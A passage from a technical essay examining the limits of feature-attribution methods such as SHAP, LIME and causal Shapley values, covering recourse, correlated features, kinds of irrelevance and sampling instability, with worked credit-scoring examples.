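The theorem also applies to whether a model ignores a feature near the case being explained, and to recourse, which is what a person could change to get a better result. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a small example of the recourse problem. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and a person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the feature's attribution is $+2$. Her score is the highest possible, so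 any change to $x$ would lower it, but she might try to increase $x$ further because it is already above average and its attribution is positive.

### Is this only a worst case?

Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all models in the class, and the bank's model may be very different from the worst one. Someone who knows more about the model can often infer more from an attribution. For instance, if income contributes linearly to the score, its attribution is the slope times the difference from average income, so dividing by that difference gives the exact slope.

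*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a version of this reply. It calls the theorem unsurprising, since a linear method shouldn't be expected to capture a highly non-linear model, and gives a different impossibility result for very simple functions. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features rather than single features. The reply is fair about the general theorem, which covers functions with many bends. However, the function $g$ above has only one bend, so even a simple model can prevent someone from inferring the sign of a slope from an attribution.

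Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate the objection with a proposition about average rather than worst-case performance. Average performance can be just as bad. Suppose the model is a wave, $f(x)=\sin(kx+\theta)$, and every starting phase $\theta$ is equally likely. With the same baseline as before, the attribution at $x=0$ is $\sin\theta\,(1-\tfrac{\sin k}{k})$ and the slope is $k\cos\theta$. Replacing $\theta$ with $\pi-\theta$ leaves the attribution unchanged and reverses the slope. So whatever the attribution is, the slope is equally likely to be positive or negative. Credit scores are unlikely to behave like random waves, so the odds of inferring the slope's sign correctly would be better for a bank's model. How much better depends on the model and has to be measured.

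The paper also includes experiments with models trained on eight datasets. Complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing on these models too, so the problem isn't confined to functions constructed for a proof.

Their alternative is to start with a specific question and query the model repeatedly near the case, which can work better than more elaborate attribution methods. In the example, entering $x=0.6$ instead of 0.5 gives 0.6 from $f$ and 0.4 from $g$, which settles the question that no attribution could. However, a finite number of queries can miss a narrow spike between two tested points, and checking combinations of many features takes far more queries than checking one feature.

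This advice assumes that people already have a question. A developer with two hundred features may not know which to ask about, and a ranking is an easy way to pick the first ten. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, the statistician Christoph Molnar objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until their targets are perfectly defined. He accepts many of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for research. His position seems reasonable for a developer who will go on to test the features, but it is less helpful to an applicant who gets the ranking in a letter and can't run the model.

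Could a better attribution method fix the recourse problem? Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that no single method can in general be both recourse-sensitive and robust. Recourse-sensitive means that the attribution points towards a change that would help the person enough, and robust means that tiny changes in the input never make the attribution jump. Suppose the score is $|x|$, and people can move $x$ by up to 1 and need half a point more. Someone at $-0.5$ has to move left, and someone at $0.5$ has to move right. So the attribution must be negative for the first person and positive for the second. If it never jumps, it must be exactly 0 for somebody in between, who could in fact have succeeded by moving outwards. The result covers counterfactual explanations too, and Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several attributions instead of one. (*The Attribution Impossibility*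 (2026) proves a separate limit, on rankings of correlated features when a model is retrained.)

### Large shares for features that make no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different criticism, that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise.

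Suppose a lender uses two facts, and all four combinations are equally common.

| | Has a job | Has no job |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 600 | 600 |
| Has no guarantor | 700 | 300 |

An applicant with a job and a guarantor scores 600, and the average is 550. The guarantor alone guarantees the 600, so the job is irrelevant in this sense. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}} = \tfrac12(600-550)+\tfrac12(600-650)=0,$$
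$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac12(650-550)+\tfrac12(600-600)=50.$$

The attribution assigns all the credit to her job, but her score would stay at 600 if she lost the job and change to 700 if the guarantor were removed.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in a small decision tree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that similar misrankings occur among yes-or-no functions of any size. Critics could still object that such functions might be rare, and that the problem comes from treating class labels as numbers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) measures how often the problem occurs by counting the cases in several datasets where an irrelevant feature scores above a relevant one. The results vary. In one dataset, nearly all features were relevant, and the only irrelevant one scored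 below several of the others. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) answers the objection about class labels with examples of misleading Shapley values in models that predict continuous quantities.

Defenders of Shapley values have a good answer to part of this criticism, because the 50 points correctly explain why this applicant scores above the average applicant. Knowing only that somebody has a job raises the expected score by 100 points, and the Shapley value gives that comparison half the weight. The 50 points are wrong only as an answer to what the score of 600 depends on, but "your job was the main reason for your score" sounds like an answer to that question. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps the Shapley rule but changes the definition of SHAP scores to avoid these misrankings.

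Kumar and colleagues find a related problem when a model multiplies its inputs. If the features are independent and average 0, the Shapley value gives each an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the small input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the large one raises it by only 1%. Kumar and colleagues trace this partly to the additivity axiom, one of the conditions that make the Shapley value unique. It requires that when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. They quote game theorists who consider this axiom less innocuous than the others.

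### Filling in an absent feature

In the guarantor example the two facts were independent. When features are correlated, even the definition of a SHAP value is in dispute.

Let the model be $f=x_1$, where $x_1$ is income and a second feature $x_2$, rent, plays no role. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0, and their correlation is 0.8. For a person at $(1,1)$, one standard deviation above average on both, the output is 1. Computing the shares requires an output for each set of known features, so the absent features must be filled in. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, draws their values from the whole population. Conditional SHAP draws them from people who share the known values.

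| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Rent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ in one row. People whose rent is one standard deviation above average have incomes that average 0.8 above, so under conditional SHAP knowing the rent raises the expected output to 0.8. The shares for income and rent are $(1, 0)$ with interventional SHAP, and with conditional SHAP they are

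$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6, \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

Janzing and colleagues defend the first answer. In their view an explanation of an algorithm should describe what happens when someone sets its inputs. Typing a new rent into the program does not alter the income in the next box, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_S=x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

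where $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest. Janzing and colleagues think that the original theory of SHAP was wrong to treat this as a mere approximation to the conditional version, and they wrote partly to stop people from "improving" the software by making it more conditional.

Conditional SHAP obeys the Shapley rule that a contributor who adds nothing gets nothing. It can still give credit to rent, which the function $f$ never uses, because the rule applies to the table of expected outputs, and knowing the rent changes those expectations.

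Their experiments add less than their argument. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly how interventional SHAP defines attribution for a linear model. Interventional SHAP came closer to this benchmark over 1,000 runs with simulated data and 1,000 with phone-sensor data. The experiments confirm that the two definitions give noticeably different numbers, but they can't show which definition is right.

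People who favour conditional SHAP want to know what information a prediction carries. A model that uses postcodes but not race can still treat racial groups differently. Interventional SHAP gives race no share of that model's predictions, while conditional SHAP may give it one. Interventional SHAP can also look arbitrary. If income ($x_1$) and rent ($x_2$) were always equal, the models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ would agree on every real customer, but interventional SHAP would attribute the first model's predictions entirely to income and the second's entirely to rent.

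Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version needs a model of how all the features vary together, which may be harder to build than the model it is meant to explain. Its results also depend on which features the analyst counts. Suppose the bank's table lists rent twice, once monthly and once yearly. The predictions stay the same, but the share of income falls from 0.6 to about 0.47, and the two copies of rent get about 0.27 each. Together, the copies now have a larger share than income, the only feature the model uses. Two fairness audits of the same model could differ in the same way if one counts a sensitive feature and its exact duplicate as one feature and the other counts them as two.

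The interventional version avoids this but queries the model about people who don't exist. If one feature is the product of two others, replacing that feature alone almost always produces an impossible record. The model's output for such records may be meaningless, because no such records were in its training data. A dishonest developer can exploit these records to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial cases SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

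Janzing's side has the better argument on the narrow question of what a program does with its inputs, since a feature that the program ignores should get an attribution of 0. But the attributions can then depend on what the program does with records that no customer will ever have.

Researchers disagree about attributions even when features are independent. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two features, each either 1 or 2. If 90% of people have a 2 on the first feature and half have a 2 on the second, a person with a 2 on both gets shares of 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Sundararajan and Najmi see a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, because the rarer value sets this person further apart from the average. Sarpong and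 Commey recommend reporting any ranking together with the assumptions behind it, and in this example a reader would need to know the baseline.

### Five ways for a feature to be irrelevant

Many of these disputes depend on what it means for a feature not to matter. In statistics, a null hypothesis specifies what the absence of an effect would be. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, apply this idea to feature importance and define several kinds of irrelevance separately.

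An example with a bathroom scale shows how much these can differ. A program predicts people's body weight from their clothed weight on the scale and the weight of their clothes. The best model subtracts the weight of the clothes from the scale reading. The example assumes that heavier people don't tend to wear heavier clothes.

| Kind of irrelevance | A feature is irrelevant if | Weight of the clothes |
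|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing the input never changes the output | Relevant |
| Marginal statistical | It is independent of the outcome | Irrelevant |
| Conditional statistical | It adds no information once we know the other features | Relevant |
| Risk-based | The best model without it predicts equally well | Relevant |
| Causal | Changing it in the world would not change the outcome | Irrelevant |

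Features like this one, which help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature, are called suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to them. These attributions are correct about the model, which does use the weight of the clothes. But a scientist would be wrong to conclude from them that heavy clothes either go with heavy bodies or cause them.

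Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which the different kinds of irrelevance coincide, and counterexamples where they don't. They also distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind that a zero in its output establishes. For example, the zero attribution for $f(x)=x$ at $x=0$ does not establish functional irrelevance, because the output changes with every change in $x$. The framework doesn't establish which definition is best, but it does show that ranking two methods by accuracy makes little sense if they are meant to detect different things.

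The distinction between functional and marginal irrelevance also applies to fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute, which is a form of marginal irrelevance. A lender could show that its program never uses an applicant's sex, which is functional irrelevance, and still fail demographic parity because other inputs carry the same information.

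### What a claim about the world needs

Applicants and scientists often care about the bottom row of the table, and by Pearl's rule, filling it in requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* gives one set of assumptions sufficient for identifying direct causes from a model. The data must include every relevant variable, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. The model must have learned the probabilities in the data exactly, and the statistical dependences in the data must match the causal structure. Under these conditions, the average change in the output when one input changes is non-zero if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. This requires less knowledge than a complete causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), because analysts don't need to know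 how the features affect one another.

Experts can often spot a consequence of the outcome, such as collection notices, but a missing variable is much harder to notice. In the pneumonia records, the aggressive treatment of asthma patients was probably such a variable, and the accuracy of the predictions did not reveal it. The paper shows that some unmeasured causes only produce false positives, and a test can remove some of these. If an unmeasured cause has no cause or effect among the features, the causal reading fails altogether.

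#### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds causal knowledge into the attribution. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues object that interventional SHAP captures only direct effects. A genetic marker that acts on a prediction entirely through other features would get no credit, although people usually consider such root causes important. Like Janzing and colleagues, they define the expected output by intervention, but they imagine intervening on the person rather than on the program's inputs. If someone's schooling changed, her income would change too, and so would her score.

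The result depends on the causal graph. This example keeps the model $f=x_1$, the correlation of 0.8 and the person at $(1,1)$, but varies what the second feature is.

| Relation between income and the second feature | Possible example | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects it | Rent | (1, 0) |
| A hidden factor affects both | Number of books at home | (1, 0) |
| It affects income | Schooling | (0.6, 0.4) |
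| Each affects the other | Health | (0.6, 0.4) |

The data and the model are identical in all four rows, so we could not tell from them which row is right, however much data we had. In every row, interventional SHAP gives $(1,0)$ and conditional SHAP gives $(0.6,0.4)$.

Analysts rarely have a full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues designed a procedure that needs only a partial causal order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether correlations within a group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. For bike rentals in Washington, D.C., they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. They also assumed the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

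"Causal Shapley Values" compares a model's bike rental predictions for two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional SHAP explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, which is a more natural explanation because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. But the example has no known right answer to compare it with, and the paper leaves it to future user studies to find out whether practitioners benefit. It is also unusually uncontroversial that season affects weather and not the reverse. A bank using the method would have to decide whether debt affects health or health affects debt.

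An older variant, asymmetric Shapley values, gives all the credit for an indirect effect to the root cause. In the schooling row, it would produce $(0.2, 0.8)$. Heskes and colleagues found that its attributions can change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, the attributions jump from $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ to $(0,\tfrac12)$.

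Even with the correct graph, causal Shapley values explain the prediction, such as a credit score, and not the outcome, such as repayment.

#### Estimating effects on the outcome

Flaxman and colleagues go straight to the outcome and leave out the predictive model. Their method, FADO, takes a table of past cases and estimates a "feature intervention effect" for each feature:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i=-1)]}{\sigma_Y}.$$

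Here $Y$ is the real outcome, $\sigma_Y$ is its standard deviation, and each feature moves from one standard deviation below its average to one above. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate this quantity, using artificial tables from eleven families of causal models. They had built the models themselves, so they could compute the true effects and correct the network's estimates.

On small test cases, SHAP gave high importance to a consequence of the outcome, as collection notices might be, while FADO estimated its effect as near 0. SHAP gave little importance to a cause that works entirely through another feature, as schooling might work through income, but FADO detected its effect. In larger tests, with 200 new causal models from each family, the correlation between FADO's estimated effects and the true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. Using each feature's correlation with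 the outcome as the estimate gave 0.60 to 0.86.

The 0.74 came from one of the families with hidden common causes. There, FADO's estimates for features with no effect were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.02 in the simplest linear family. The causal models in all these tests came from the same families as the training data. The tests are good evidence that the method works when the real process resembles one of those families, but a user can't normally confirm this resemblance from the table.

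Flaxman and colleagues state that when several causal models fit the data equally well, FADO averages their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. Suppose a feature and an outcome both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.8. The effect $\tau$ is 1.6 if the feature causes the outcome and 0 if the outcome causes the feature. Both directions fit such data equally well, so if they were equally common in training, FADO's estimate would approach 0.8 as the table grew, which is wrong in either case. An experiment that changed the feature for randomly chosen people would show which direction is right, without a causal graph or an attribution.

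## Sampling error and instability when one model is explained repeatedly

The proofs in the previous section concern exact attributions. Software usually estimates them from a random sample, so a second run on the same model and applicant can give a different answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 loan applications. A neural network gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One SHAP run ranked the loan amount, existing loans and the loan's duration highest, while another run on the same network and application ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

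| Feature | Attribution over five runs | Rank over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 |
| Duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

This applicant's explanations are unusually unstable. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

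Even when the model stays fixed (retraining it is a separate source of variation), an explanation can change for four reasons. The software may draw a different random sample. The analyst may choose different baseline data or different settings, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood. The input may also change slightly, for example when an applicant corrects her income by £10. More computation reduces only the variation from random sampling.

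### The standard error of a sampled Shapley value

The simplest way to estimate a feature's Shapley value, which Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) describe in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, is to draw $m$ random sets of other features, record the change $d_k$ in the output when the feature joins each set, and take the mean:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k.$$

If the changes have standard deviation $s$, each has variance $s^2$. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of $m$ changes has variance $ms^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, which leaves $s^2/m$. The standard error is therefore $s/\sqrt{m}$.

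Suppose a model outputs a probability of default, the changes for income have a standard deviation of $s = 0.20$, and the software draws 100 of them. The standard error is 0.02, and a 95% interval extends $1.96 \times 0.02 \approx 0.039$ on either side of the estimate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many draws.

Now suppose that the estimates are 0.10 for income and 0.07 for debt, from separate samples with the same $s$ and $m$. The difference is 0.03, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028$, so its 95% interval runs from about $-0.025$ to $0.085$. Either feature could have the larger Shapley value. For a difference of this size to reach significance, each feature would need about

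$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 (0.20^2 + 0.20^2) \approx 342$$

samples, by Goldwasser and Hooker's formula.

Even 342 samples may be too few, because that number is enough only if the new estimates again differ by at least 0.03. If the true difference is 0.03, the new estimates will differ by less than that about half the time, and the result will then not be statistically significant. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 700 samples. A true difference of 0.003 would require a hundred times as many, and no number of samples can rank two features that are exactly tied.

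The calculation changes if the estimates share samples. Kernel SHAP estimates all the features together, so their errors may be positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.009, and income would rank clearly above debt even though their separate intervals overlap. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes a similar point about uncertainty in the output values stored in a decision tree. One feature's lowest attribution and another's highest may come from different sets of stored values, so a fair comparison uses the same set for both.

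### How often the ranking changes

A bank that names the top feature out of twenty is comparing it with nineteen others, and it picked that feature because its estimate was highest. Goldwasser and Hooker use a test that accounts for this. They tried it on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The rate of wrong rankings stayed at or below the chosen limit in every setting. But on German Credit, with a 5% limit, the test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases. In the best case it confirmed the top six.

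An analyst who keeps sampling and testing until the result is significant will make false claims more than 5% of the time. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever sampling stops. Another discards the samples behind each failed comparison and draws new ones. The second algorithm does most of its sampling for features that are hard to rank. For one person in a census dataset, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which ranked clearly first.

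Hwang and colleagues measured how often feature rankings change between runs at a typical sample size. They filled in absent features from 100 randomly chosen rows of training data, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. With the same type of neural network, the top feature differed between two runs in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit, 5.9% on a diabetes dataset, and 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, a much larger set of borrowers. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100 on Give Me Some Credit reduced changes in the top three features from 49% of comparisons to 19%. Rankings could change even when the model's prediction was confident.

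The attributions usually changed little, but many features had similar attributions, so a small error was enough to reorder them. Part of the instability therefore comes from ranking the features, and a letter that described two reasons as about equally important would be more stable than a letter that ranked one above the other.

Repeating the computation takes a long time for a whole portfolio but not for a single borrower. One set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or about ten seconds each. At that rate, a bank could explain a single refusal five times in under a minute.

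### S-LIME: sampling until the selection is repeatable

LIME usually reports only a few features, and random sampling affects which ones it selects. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies of the case each time. Each run selected five features, but only three appeared consistently across runs.

The usual selection procedure adds features one at a time. At each step it takes the feature most correlated with what the line has not yet explained. S-LIME adds a hypothesis test to this step. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the scores of the two best candidates. The test estimates whether the first would still beat the second on a fresh set of copies. If not, the software increases the number of copies from $n$ to

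$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p}}\right)^2$$

and starts again. Here $Z_p$ is the observed gap between the candidates in standard errors, and $Z_\alpha$ is the gap required. For example, if 1,000 copies give a gap of 0.8 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME will use about 4,200. It needs an upper limit as well, because two equally important features would keep it sampling forever.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between two runs by dividing the number of features that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. A value of 1 means the two runs have the same features. They averaged this over all pairs from 20 runs.

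| Case | First feature: LIME | First feature: S-LIME | First five: LIME | First five: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The sepsis model was a neural network whose input was 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, so LIME had 600 features to choose from. S-LIME could use up to 100,000 copies, while LIME used 1,000, so a large improvement is unsurprising. The test is useful because it shows when 1,000 copies are too few.

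Runs can agree with each other even when a straight line fits the model poorly, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a line with a few features may be a poor approximation to a network of this kind. S-LIME also requires the analyst to choose the neighbourhood width. In the bank example, different neighbourhoods gave different weights for income. More copies would make each weight more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

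### Credible intervals and bootstrap intervals

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP attach an interval to each feature's weight. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, start from the linear models that LIME and Kernel SHAP fit, and treat the misfit as random error:

$$f(z) = \phi^{\top} z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

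The vector $\phi$ holds the feature weights, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the importance the method gives to the altered copy $z$. The method starts with weak assumptions about $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$ and uses Bayes' rule to update them with the model's outputs, which gives a probability distribution for each weight. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of this distribution, and its centre is the estimate that ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP would give from the same copies.

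Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 copies and checked how often they contained the "true" weight, defined as the same method's answer from 10,000 copies. The proportion ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP, so the BayesSHAP intervals were sometimes too narrow. The intervals are therefore fairly good predictions of what LIME or SHAP would produce after much more sampling.

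The same framework gives an estimate of how many more copies a desired precision will take. After $S$ copies, the number still needed for a 95% margin of $W$ is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the fit and $\bar\pi$ is the average importance of the copies. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$, $S = 200$ and a margin of 0.02, it comes to about 570. The answer varies a lot between cases. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the higher levels of precision, which is a good reason not to use one default for everything.

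Slack and colleagues also report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than LIME's and SHAP's when the input changed slightly, though BayesSHAP showed no significant difference on German Credit. The credible intervals probably contributed little to this gain, because they don't change the central estimate. The more likely cause is the Bayesian versions' sampling procedure, which queries the model on the altered copies of the input whose outputs the fitted line predicts least certainly.

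A bootstrap interval needs fewer assumptions. The software draws 100 values with replacement from the 100 recorded changes for income in the earlier example, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages them. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Here that would give roughly the same $\pm 0.039$, without any new queries to the model. However, if all 100 changes relied on the same few baseline customers, redrawing can't show how other customers would have changed the result.

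*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) compares intervals from repeated runs with and without bootstrapping. On a diabetes dataset, the widths were nearly identical for LIME (0.005 both ways), Kernel SHAP (0.0043 and 0.0042) and BayesLIME (0.012 both ways). On an artificial dataset with 100 features, Kernel SHAP's intervals were about $10^{44}$ wide by either method, presumably because of a numerical failure, which an interval can at least reveal.

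Madaan and colleagues found almost no relation between a feature's importance and the precision of its estimate. The average correlation between a feature's attribution and its uncertainty was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the artificial data. The repeatability of LIME's ranking also varied between cases. It was almost perfect for about 69% of the cases they sampled from the diabetes data, but for only about 28% of the artificial ones.

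### Small changes to the input

An early line of research changed the input instead of the random sample. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation $e$ can move relative to the input:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

They searched for the nearby input $x'$ that gave the largest ratio. In one example, a network classified two almost indistinguishable photographs as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their saliency maps looked very different. Ordinary random noise on a handwritten digit also changed the explanations considerably, while the prediction hardly changed. LIME and other methods that query the model on altered copies of the input were less stable than methods based on slopes. Some of LIME's instability may have been sampling error,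 since its explanation can change even when the input doesn't.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, treated unstable explanations as a security risk. Their program adjusted an image in small steps to alter its importance map as much as possible, while limiting how much any pixel could change and keeping only versions with the same predicted label. It could shift importance away from the pixels originally ranked most important or into a region the attacker chose. They produced very different maps for three attribution methods. Because the program searched for the worst change, its success doesn't indicate how often maps change by accident.

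An unstable explanation can still be correct. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, $f(a,b) = \max(a,b)$. At $a = 1.01$ and $b = 1.00$, the output is 1.01 and only $a$ has a non-zero slope. At $a = 1.00$ and $b = 1.01$, the output is the same, but only $b$ has a non-zero slope. Both saliency results are exact. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in neural networks, which consist of many nearly linear pieces with abrupt changes of slope between them.

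Averaging over a neighbourhood can make the explanation steadier, and in this example it would give both inputs about equal credit. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the explanation can change for a variant of LIME and for a method that averages slopes. The limit is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the altered copies, so doubling the spread halves the limit. However, the explanation then describes a wider region and hides the abrupt change at the point of interest. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that a developer looking for faults may want to see such details, whereas someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs explanations at least as stable as the model. That seems right, although making an explanation steadier does not make it more causal.

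### What a stability guarantee promises

More recent work provides guarantees of stability instead of examples of instability. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that select part of the input, such as a quarter of the patches in a photograph. It tests a selection by hiding the rest of the input and checking the model's prediction. In one example, LIME's selection was enough for the model to classify the image as a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

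They call an explanation hard-stable if revealing up to $r$ more features never changes the prediction. Checking every combination is rarely feasible, so they also define soft stability. Its measure is the stability rate $\tau_r$, the proportion of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, they try $N$ random additions and count. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

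$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this takes 738 sampled additions, regardless of the model's size. If the prediction stays the same for all of 59 sampled additions, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it allows rare exceptions. An older method gives a guarantee without exceptions, but only for a smoothed version of the model, which is usually less accurate.

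The tests of explanations used 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets. For the photographs, LIME and SHAP selections had higher stability rates than selections based on slopes, and all three had higher rates than random selections. For the tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart.

The guarantee covers what the model does when more of the same input becomes visible, but not whether LIME would select the same patches on a second run or after a small change to the pixels. Two quite different selections from the same photograph could both have a stability rate of 99%.

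### Narrow intervals around misleading numbers

An interval covers only the error in computing a chosen quantity. In the previous section, a rising and a falling function shared an attribution of $+0.5$. That attribution is exact, so its interval has zero width, but an applicant still can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the feature's value.

One popular way to stabilise SHAP is to replace the baseline data with 100 typical profiles constructed by K-means clustering. Repeated runs then agree closely. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that 89% of these explanations differed in their top three features from an explanation that used all the training data as its baseline. When the baseline was a random sample of 100 borrowers, only 6% did. K-means changes the baseline and so changes what the attribution means, which readers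 can't detect from the close agreement between runs.

A ranking can also stay misleading with more samples. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When absent words were filled in at random, "confusing" and "fun" always ranked as the most influential, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" remained misleading in most cases as the number of samples grew. They are misleading relative to the paper's own ranking of how much each word really contributed, which a critic could dispute, and more samples would not settle that dispute.

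Analysts also choose which function to explain. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) applies SHAP to the true average outcome among people with given features, rather than to a trained model's output. It derives confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP value across a population. The true average outcome is unknown, so the method estimates it from data and corrects for the bias that the estimate introduces.

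A bank could therefore publish two 95% intervals for the importance of income. One, for income's importance to the bank's scoring program, would shrink as the bank ran more queries. The other, for income's importance in predicting repayment among its customers, would shrink only as more customers repaid or defaulted. Both intervals could be right even if they didn't overlap. Neither would estimate how many more people would repay if their incomes rose.

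## Correlated features, retraining and disagreement between methods

Every comparison in the previous section kept the model fixed. But banks retrain their models, and a new model can be as accurate as the old one while relying on different inputs. Explanations of the two models may then give different main reasons, even if both explanations are exactly right.

### Why equally accurate models can rely on different inputs

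Suppose a measure of repayment $y$ depends on income $x_1$ and rent $x_2$, each in standard deviations from its average:

$$y = 0.55x_1 + 0.45x_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The noise has a variance of 1, so a model with exactly these weights has an expected squared error of 1, and no model can do better. If we move an amount $\delta$ of weight from income to rent, each prediction changes by $\delta(x_2-x_1)$ and the expected error rises by

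$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2) = 2\delta^2(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between income and rent. Moving 0.3 of weight raises the error by 18% if the features are uncorrelated, but by only 1.8% if $\rho = 0.9$. When two features rarely differ much, it hardly matters which one a model uses.

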